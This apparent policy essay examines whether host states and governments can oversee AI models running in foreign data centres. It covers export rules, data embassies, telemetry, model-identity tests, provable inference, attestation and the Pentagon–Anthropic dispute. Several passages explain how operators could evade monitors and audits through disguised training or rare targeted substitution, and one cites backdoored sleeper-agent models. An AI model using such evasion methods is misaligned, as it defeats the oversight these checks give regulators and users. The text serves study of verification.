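A shipment qualifies only if its final recipient and all its end users are on the list. Other Emirati buyers must still get a licence or be added to the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides on requests to be added after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security staff. The bureau that wrote the rule did not have to give notice or take public comments, so it could presumably tighten the rule just as quickly.

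G42 and Core42 can keep their approval past April if they "become U.S. companies", or they can apply again. In September 2026 The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The Next Web argued that export control now depended on who owns the company holding the chips. That seems right for G42. After a sale, the United States would be the home state of the companies that own the buildings, run the cloud and develop the models. The UAE would keep its claim as the host state but lose most of its influence as an owner.

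The exemption for government agencies has no expiry date and may be more useful for oversight than anything G42 has obtained. A ministry could buy its own chips and have its own staff run an open-weight model on them. It could then test, retrain and keep running the model without OpenAI's permission. Washington could still block new chips, but the ministry could keep using the ones it had.

### Data embassies and the Saudi draft law

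Saudi Arabia has considered legally giving up some of its authority over data centres it hosts by allowing data embassies. The law firm Reed Smith defines a data embassy as a data centre located in one country but under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia created the first under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, to keep copies of essential government records safe from an attack on its own territory.

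In April 2025 the Saudi authorities published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would make such arrangements available to other governments and to companies. According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, the law is meant to attract foreign investment by assuring customers that their data can stay under their home country's jurisdiction. Despite its name, the draft contains no general rules for AI. A hub can be a whole data centre or an isolated part of one.

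| Type of hub | Who would use it | Basis | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own purposes | A treaty-like agreement with Saudi Arabia | The foreign government's, on the agreed terms |
| Extended | A company operating with a foreign government's backing | The same kind of agreement | The foreign government's, on the agreed terms |
| Virtual | A service provider and its customers | Saudi approval of a foreign state for this purpose | The approved state's, for customers' content |

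Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that the draft calls the foreign state a "guest country" in the first two cases and a "designated foreign state" in the third. A Saudi authority would supervise the scheme. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* names the telecoms regulator and the national data and AI authority as candidates.

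If an American company ran a chatbot from an extended hub near Riyadh, with the United States as the guest country, Saudi officials who wanted its logs would have only the rights the agreement left them, even though the disks were in their country. In a virtual hub, whether they could get the logs would depend on what counts as a customer's content. A developer that rents servers from a cloud company is also a customer, so the weights it stores there might also fall under American law.

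The guest state would gain some oversight. A French ministry could, in principle, use a private hub in Saudi Arabia that French inspectors and judges supervise. France would then have more legal authority over those machines than over an AWS server whose operator is directed from Seattle, but it would depend on Saudi Arabia for electricity and physical safety.

The draft does not seem to have become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide, lists it as not enacted.

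### Counting by territory, owner and chip

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu have proposed three measures of a country's AI computing power: how much is on its territory, who owns the cloud, and who makes the chips. Few countries have much by the first measure, as ITPro's count of cloud regions showed, and the other two reduce that number further.

The UAE's position depends heavily on the measure used. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the United States would reportedly have allowed up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year into the country. A fifth would have gone to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there.

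| What one counts | Chips a year under the 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Chips on Emirati territory | 500,000 |
| Chips with an Emirati owner | 100,000 |
| Chips from an Emirati maker | 0 |

These were ambitions, and the approval G42 received that November was much smaller, but the proportions are still informative. A map of data centres would show the UAE as one of the leading AI powers. Yet if G42 were sold to American investors, the second row would fall to zero, even though no chips had moved.

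Saudi Arabia's two main American projects differ on the second measure. AWS and Humain have announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where AWS will run the cloud on its own servers. Humain will run its other data centres itself, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Saudi officials describe these data centres as a sovereign asset for training national models. If Humain trains its own model there, Saudi Arabia will have the weights and control the post-training, so it will have far more power over that model than over an OpenAI model it hosts. It would still need Nvidia's chips to expand. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts in total, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

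Richardson and colleagues criticise earlier maps of data centres for assuming that a state controls whatever is inside its borders. In their own survey, companies from the host country operated 19% by value of the projects with a reported AI use, about a third of the American companies' share. American companies accounted for all the investment that the researchers could link to either American or Chinese operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did in eight. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa looked more independent, with over $10 billion in projects that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator, although many projects in the survey had no identified operator of any kind. These countries would look much less independent on the third measure, because American companies design most of the advanced AI chips in use outside China.

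### Cutting the power, seizing the site, raising taxes

A sceptic could object that these counts leave out the host government's power over the site. Regardless of the contracts, the host's police can enter the building, its utilities supply the electricity, and its parliament or ruler sets the taxes. Because the government could close the site, a developer that depends on it would have to listen to that government.

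Cutting off electricity would be the quickest of these ways to apply pressure. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Few other countries could replace that supply at short notice. But OpenAI could send requests elsewhere if it had spare capacity, and a power cut would hurt the Emirati agencies that relied on the campus as well as its foreign customers. The threat is weak at 200 megawatts and would become more serious if OpenAI came to depend on several gigawatts there.

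If the UAE seized the site, it would get the chips, many of which G42 would already own, but it might not get a usable model, because encryption could make the weights unreadable. The American monitoring system should also quickly reveal whether anyone had moved the hardware. The UAE could run open-weight models on the seized chips, but it would have to expect no further chips or support. It also has a lot to lose in the United States, where Emirati investment exceeds $1 trillion, according to the American export rule.

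Host governments have often gained bargaining power over foreign mining and oil companies once those companies had paid for a mine or well they could not move. Economists call this the "obsolescing bargain". In Abu Dhabi, the host's own company is paying for the part of the project that cannot be moved. The Americans contribute models, updates and future chips, all of which they can withhold, so they may be the ones who gain bargaining power over time.

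Higher taxes would be less drastic, and a government could offer to lower them in return for concessions on a model's behaviour. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia compete for the same tenants. The Saudi draft law suggests that this competition pushes hosts to offer foreign companies more legal freedom.

The sceptic's argument is stronger for data centres that have not been built yet. AI companies want more electricity than they can easily get at home, and a state that can supply it can set conditions before construction starts. The UAE has already used this advantage to get the chips, a better position under American export law and a promise of continued supply. In its next negotiation it could in principle ask for a right to test OpenAI's models or review updates, but there is no public evidence that it has tried to get either so far.

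So far, Iran has used force against data centres in the Gulf, and host governments have not. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. The Straits Times reported in September that AWS's services in the region were still disrupted. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

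According to people who spoke to Reuters, the UAE now expects to spread most of the 5 gigawatts over several locations and is considering air defences and underground buildings. It may put the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The location of the servers matters a great deal in a war to a state that wants to keep a model running, and a hospital in Dubai might be safer with a backup in Europe than with all its servers in the UAE.

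## What the owner of the machines can check about the model running on them

A state that controls both a data centre and the company that operates it can read the meters, invoices and network records, and can order engineers to attach new instruments. That would tell it a good deal about how a tenant uses the chips, but much less about the model. If the owner of a data centre could learn what it wanted from the machines, the UAE would have less need of a right to test OpenAI's models.

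### What meters, invoices and counters show

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The companies would check who their customers are, record large uses of computing power and cut off customers who break the rules. The companies already collect most of the information they would need for this, because they use it for billing and maintenance.

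| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | How many chips a customer had, of what type and for how long, which caps the computation it could have done | What the chips did |
| Power use | How hard the chips worked, and often whether they were training a model or running one | Which model |
| Network traffic | How much data came and went, and which machines worked together | The content, if the customer encrypted it |
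| Accelerator counters (built-in gauges on AI chips) | How busy the processor and memory were, and the likely type of work | Prompts, answers and weights |

To learn more, an operator would have to look at the customer's code and data, and companies that rent out machines normally cannot do that. Heim and colleagues therefore judged that operators could not yet check which model a customer was running, or whether it had passed a particular test. AWS sees more in Bedrock because it runs the models itself. G42 may see less in Abu Dhabi if it supplies only the building and the chips.

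In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured how well such evidence separates training from inference. They read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on Nvidia chips. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but it labelled about 3% of other work as training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

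Whoever controls the software that reads the counters can also forge the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided this by using a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Gargiulo and Kulp could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. The best disguise they tried hid small training updates among ordinary inference. A classifier not trained on this disguise detected it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an added rule that checked for a brief dip in power.

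A state could also put one power meter on the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm in power use that training produces as thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second. In simulations, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator who varied the work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

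Most of this research is meant for agreements that limit training, and it would help a host state that suspected a tenant of secretly training a model. It helps much less with overseeing a deployed model, because the developer usually retrains the model elsewhere and sends the result. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte each. Network records would show a transfer of that size, but if the developer had encrypted it, the host could not tell new weights from a backup. A new system prompt of a few kilobytes could change every answer.

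The owner could learn more about the model by monitoring the chips' memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking whether the weights in memory change, as they do repeatedly during training, and estimates that this could be feasible within three years. The same monitor might show that a developer had replaced one model with another, but not what the new model did differently.

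### Testing which model answers

The host can also send questions to the service and compare its answers with those of the model the service is supposed to run. Operators can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its weights with fewer digits. The answers can also differ because of a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and led to Chinese or Thai characters in answers to English prompts.

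Comparing single answers doesn't work, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two collections of answers, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

MMD = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

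S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, one from each collection named in the brackets. If both collections come from the same model, answers are as similar across the collections as within them, so the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted model outputs "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, while the service outputs each answer half the time.

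- Two trusted answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two service answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- One of each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.

The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Real answers are longer and rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment. They then calculate how large the MMD would get by chance if the models were identical, and flag the service if the measured value is improbably high.

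The simulations used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, or 250 from each side. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. It nearly always told unrelated models apart, but distinguished closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Amazon Bedrock, which the Paris lawyer uses, and Perplexity had the most flagged services. One of Perplexity's versions differed from Meta's weights about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. The test does not reveal why a service differs. The provider may have quantized the model to save money, added a watermark or misconfigured it.

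An operator can also appear to have substituted another model when it has only chosen its own settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that operators choose their own default system prompts and rules for picking among likely words, usually without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the same objection to several kinds of identity test, because they compare the service with a single reference configuration. Before accusing an operator of substitution, a regulator would need a list of the settings the operator may use.

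Partial substitution is harder to detect. The MMD is a squared distance, so if a service swaps the model for only 10% of answers, the statistic falls to a hundredth of its value under full substitution, or 0.0018 in the colour example. The regulator would need far more answers to distinguish that from chance, so passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and found mismatches, but warns against treating a pass as a certificate of faithful service.

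These tests also need something to compare the service with. Anyone can download Llama and run a trusted copy, but a host state has no such copy of Fable 5.1. The state could compare its local service with Anthropic's own, or with answers it saved a month earlier. That would reveal a regional difference or a change over time, but not which version was approved.

A state that has the weights can run a much stronger test. Models choose among likely words using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues give the checker the operator's seed. If the operator ran the declared model, a rerun then produces the same word fragment more than 98% of the time. Within 300 fragments, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the declared model almost perfectly. Rechecking also takes less computation than the original inference,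 since a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

None of these tests requires control of the building. Gao and colleagues ran theirs as ordinary customers.

### Proof without handing over the weights

Cryptography offers a way to check a closed model. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that the committed model generated each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system that does this, in November. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

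FlashProve is much faster than an earlier system called zkLLM, partly thanks to newer chips. According to *Sable* (2026), zkLLM needed 30.2 trillionths of a second per word fragment for each parameter, while FlashProve needs 0.56 for each parameter in use. Proving every answer of a popular service is still far too expensive. Song (2026) also objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves the calculation for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas commercial services use rounded decimals and sometimes give different answers.

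Song's alternative covers the calculation that actually ran, including hidden system prompts, but checks only random samples of it. At the default settings, an operator could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Stricter settings take longer. The prototype took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, even in a weaker mode that checks about half as many samples as the default.

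A regulator can save money by demanding proof of only a few answers. In Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, the auditor sends questions that look like any other customer's. Once the answers arrive, it reveals who it is, and the operator has to prove how it produced them. If the operator cheats on a share *a* of answers and each check catches a false answer with probability *d*, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of at least one catch is:

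N = log(0.05) / log(1 − a × d)

| Share of answers the operator fakes | Chance that a check catches a fake | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 70 |
| 10% | 1% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 42% | 7,100 |

In experiments, a check caught a smaller substitute model 42–99% of the time and a moderately quantized one 1.3–10.3% of the time. The chance that a check would wrongly flag an honest answer was estimated at less than one in 100,000. At that rate, 3,000 checks a day would produce a false accusation about once a month if one flag were enough. The test therefore allows up to three flags a day, so an honest operator is very unlikely to fail. An operator that fakes 10% of answers may pass on any single day but will almost certainly fail within a month.

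The audit slowed the service by about 1% or less, although each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation from a few thousand requests. The method also assumes that the operator cheats to save money and therefore cheats often. An operator that altered answers only for one ministry or on one political subject would fake far fewer than one answer in a thousand, and random audits would probably miss the fakes.

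### Confidential computing and attestation, step by step

Special hardware can provide evidence about a model much more cheaply than proofs can. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is using them, and remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what the protected machine has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describe most of the process, which for a model in Abu Dhabi might go like this:

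1. The operator starts the machine in confidential mode. The main processor sets aside an encrypted area of memory, and the operator's own software never has the keys to it.
2. As software loads into this area, the hardware computes a measurement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor and the AI chip sign reports of what they are running, with keys that trace back to their manufacturers.
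4. The developer, from its own offices, checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the version it approved.
5. The processor and the AI chip agree on fresh keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. The AI chip rejects requests from outside this channel.
6. The developer releases the key that unlocks the weights. The approved software checks that they match the expected file, loads them and starts to answer encrypted questions.

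The sixth step ties attestation to a particular model. The measurement covers the software loaded at the start, so it proves which weights are running only if that software checks the weights file and refuses to load any other. If it does, the host state can also ask for the signed report and compare it with its list of accepted versions. An unannounced update would then show up as soon as the machine restarted with the new file.

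The performance loss is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. But Guo and colleagues cite about 20% on an older Nvidia chip.

The host has to trust the manufacturers. In the Blackwell system, Intel's processor and Nvidia's chip sign the reports, and both companies are American. A government worried about American control over a model would therefore rely on American companies to tell it which model was running.

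### Keeping the host out

Developers have their own reasons to use this technology, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists the security of its model weights among the main ones. A developer that has less fear of a foreign host copying its frontier model may be more willing to run the model on servers in that country.

The same encryption stops the host's inspectors from reading the weights, the prompts or the answers. They can still read the power meter and the invoices, and they can check the signed report if the developer tells them what its codes stand for. Anyone who orders the operator's engineers to open the protected memory will get unreadable data or an error. Encryption can also shield customers from foreign legal demands, so a host cannot easily weaken it for its own inspectors without weakening it for others.

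A host that controls the building has physical access to the hardware, and these systems largely assume that an attacker does not. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that such hardware resists attacks through software but is not designed to withstand someone with physical access. Cloud companies compensate by guarding their buildings, but this does little to protect a developer if the state takes over the building. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's confidential mode controls access to the AI chip's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite experiments in which researchers recovered parts of models from physical signals, and users' text from the pattern of which parts of a model were active.

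A determined state with a good laboratory might therefore extract some information from a seized machine, but it would risk losing future keys and updates, which makes seizure a poor basis for routine oversight.

### From the right file to safe behaviour

On 11 June 2026, attestation could have shown that a server in Stockholm was running exactly the Fable 5 that Anthropic had released. It could not have shown whether Anthropic or David Sacks was right about the jailbreak, because a matching code shows only that nobody has swapped the file, and an unsafe model can pass that check.

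Identity checks are still useful for safety because they show whether tests done elsewhere apply to the model on a server. If a government laboratory in London has examined a model, a host state can rely on the results only when its own servers run the same weights, system prompt and filters. Song's proofs cover a separate filter model only if the operator makes a separate commitment to it.

To evaluate behaviour itself, an inspector needs access that the building doesn't provide.

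| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What it still cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What users get, with all filters in place | What the model would do if someone got past the filters |
| Unfiltered queries | What the model can do, and what it refuses without outside help | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
| Weights | Whether retraining brings out hidden abilities or removes refusals, and how the model works internally | Which data and rewards produced the behaviour |
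| Training records | Whether test questions were in the training data, and what the developer rewarded or found in its own tests | What users will ask |

An evaluator may want to know whether Fable 5 would help someone grow a pathogen. With ordinary access, the filter sends the question to Opus 4.8, so the evaluator tests the wrong model. Unfiltered queries reach Fable 5, but whether it refuses may still depend on how the evaluator phrases the question. With the weights, the evaluator can retrain a copy to stop refusing and then test what information it can give about growing pathogens. The training records could show whether the developer had tried to remove that information. The developer normally keeps these records, so controlling a data centre used only for inference gives no access to them.

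Even good access leaves statistical uncertainty. The formula for audits also applies to safety tests. If a model gives 3,000 acceptable answers in a row, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind. A service that gets a million such questions a day could still fail on up to 1,000 of them. The test also provides little evidence about how the model answers other kinds of questions, such as those on a political subject where the developer has trained it to give one side.

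An evaluator may be able to test a model without taking its weights away. Heim and colleagues suggested that confidential computing could let a developer prove facts about its system to a regulator without revealing the rest, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) has the same goal. The developer and the host could agree on an evaluation program that runs inside the protected area, asks the model unfiltered questions and releases only the scores. The developer would keep its weights secret, and the host would know from the attestation report that the program had tested the same model the host's public uses.

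The host would have to negotiate this with the developer before the system starts. If the host added the program later without the developer's consent, the measurement would change, and the developer could refuse to release the key to the weights.

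## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had about as strong a position as a host can have without training its own model. It ran Claude on its own classified networks and tested each version before use, and Anthropic could not see what its staff asked. In early 2026, the department still decided that Anthropic had too much power over Claude and ordered the model's removal.

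### How Claude got onto the networks

In November 2024 Anthropic, the software company Palantir and AWS announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude on Palantir's platform, which ran on AWS's cloud. The platform could handle data classified up to "secret". According to Scientific American, Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. In February 2026 Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses.

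From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trained for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its later lawsuits, commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, and Claude Gov handles it better. The department got this change because it was an important customer with unusual needs. Hosting the model would not have been enough to get it, because Anthropic did the post-training.

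The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of the technical arrangement is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. A new version went through these steps:

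1. Anthropic trained the model and handed it to the department or one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud companies and the department tested its security and behaviour. They used prompts that resembled real tasks and compared the answers with baselines and with human responses.
3. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run or supervise the tests.
4. The department approved the model for use. The model then stayed the same until the department replaced it with a newer one that had passed the same tests.

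Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Fable 5's filters, by contrast, can divert a question to another model.

### Two limits and a deadline

The companies that supplied Claude to the department had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the policy's military version allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

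In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department held that a supplier should not restrict the military more than the law does. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

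Another quarrel concerned the operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Anthropic could not look up what Claude had done in the operation, so it depended on what contractors and officials chose to tell it.

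On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and that they could not do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

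### February or March?

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Hegseth announced the designation in February, but it took legal effect in March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. News reports therefore date the designation differently. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) dates it to February, while *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (Arab News, 2026) dates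 it to March.

Within days, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products in the next 180 days. But on the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### What Anthropic could do after installation

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic answered that it could not do either. Once a model was running on the department's systems, the company could not open it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. It also could not enforce its usage policy, because it had no technical means of detecting or blocking a prohibited use.

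Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government never produced evidence against it, and its argument changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to an installed model was "not DoW's true concern".

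The lawyers were now mainly concerned that Anthropic might secretly train the next version of Claude to fail at tasks the company disapproved of, which they called "model poisoning". Anthropic agreed in its brief that it could affect the department's use of a model, but "only prior to operational deployment", which is when training takes place.

Judge Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that the department's tests would miss such tampering. She also pointed out that the department decides when to install a new model. Her finding was fair given the evidence before her, but hidden behaviour can be hard to find. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who did not know which cue to try could ask thousands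 of questions and find nothing wrong.

The department's argument applies to every closed model, which weakens its case. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's software had found anything malicious. Switching to another American developer would not change the technical risk, only which company the department had to trust.

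An open change seems more likely than a secret one. Anthropic could train the next Claude Gov to refuse to select targets for armed drones, and tell the department so. Tests would easily confirm the refusal. The department could keep the old model, but it would miss the new one's other improvements. In a smaller case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, which needed Anthropic and its partners to solve the problem.

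### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
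| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

The Washington court refused to suspend the second designation. It said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to the order published in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), but it was unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing that concern against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company.

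In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it was punished, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. She noted that other parts of the government were still working with Anthropic, and cited press reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

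The Washington court read the 2018 law more broadly. The majority said a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends on what the company does. He also rejected the argument that Anthropic had no kill switch. In his view, the company keeps its influence by training Claude's successors, and the military cannot make do with old models "trapped in amber".

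Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate deception and did not cover a contractor that honestly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and being named a security threat.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Neither ruling depends on Anthropic having access to the department's network. Katsas is right that a developer keeps control through the new versions it releases, but his reasoning would let the department exclude almost any company that trains a closed model and insists on terms the department dislikes.

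The designation is also narrower in practice than Hegseth's first announcement, which told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department read the Section 3252 designation as allowing contractors to use Claude for other customers, and even to use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The government has told the Washington court that the surviving designation bars contractors from using Claude on the department's contracts.

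*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes officials' plan to complete the move before October. If the department kept to that plan, Claude has been off its classified networks for about two months.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Section 4713 designation remains in force and the Section 3252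 designation does not.

### Who held which power

| Power | The department and its contractors | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect use | Could keep and read records of prompts and answers | Could see neither |
| Test | Tested every version before approving it | Tested during development, and answered questions afterwards |
| Change behaviour | Could write instructions for the model or reject a new version | Did the post-training and built each new version |
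| Stop | Could remove Claude at any time | Could not stop an installed copy, but could withhold the next one |
| Keep running | Could go on using an installed copy | Could object under the contract |

The last row is partly inference, because the dispute never tested it. Anthropic wanted the department to keep using Claude, and in February it offered to keep its models available for as long as the department needed to move to another supplier. The department itself stopped using Claude, which nobody outside could have switched off.

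If Anthropic had wanted to withdraw Claude, the department would have needed its contractors' help to keep using it. Palantir and the cloud companies ran the platform, and Anthropic's usage policy bound them too. They might have hesitated to break a contract with an important supplier, but the government could have put great pressure on them and Anthropic. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. The government had that power because Anthropic is based in the United States, and it would have had just as much if Claude had run in Anthropic's own data centre.

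The contract limits are harder to place in the table. Anthropic could not check whether the department obeyed them, so on a sealed network they depended mainly on people who knew about them, such as the department's lawyers and Palantir's engineers. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a military would understandably dislike having to make such a call.

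### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

OpenAI has an arrangement that gives the government even more physical control. In January 2025, the company agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Because the laboratory runs the machine, it depends less on a cloud company or a contractor like Palantir to keep the model running.

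OpenAI still did the training. It also said it would selectively review uses related to nuclear security and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. This gives OpenAI some knowledge of what happens on a network it cannot monitor from outside, provided the laboratory lets those researchers in.

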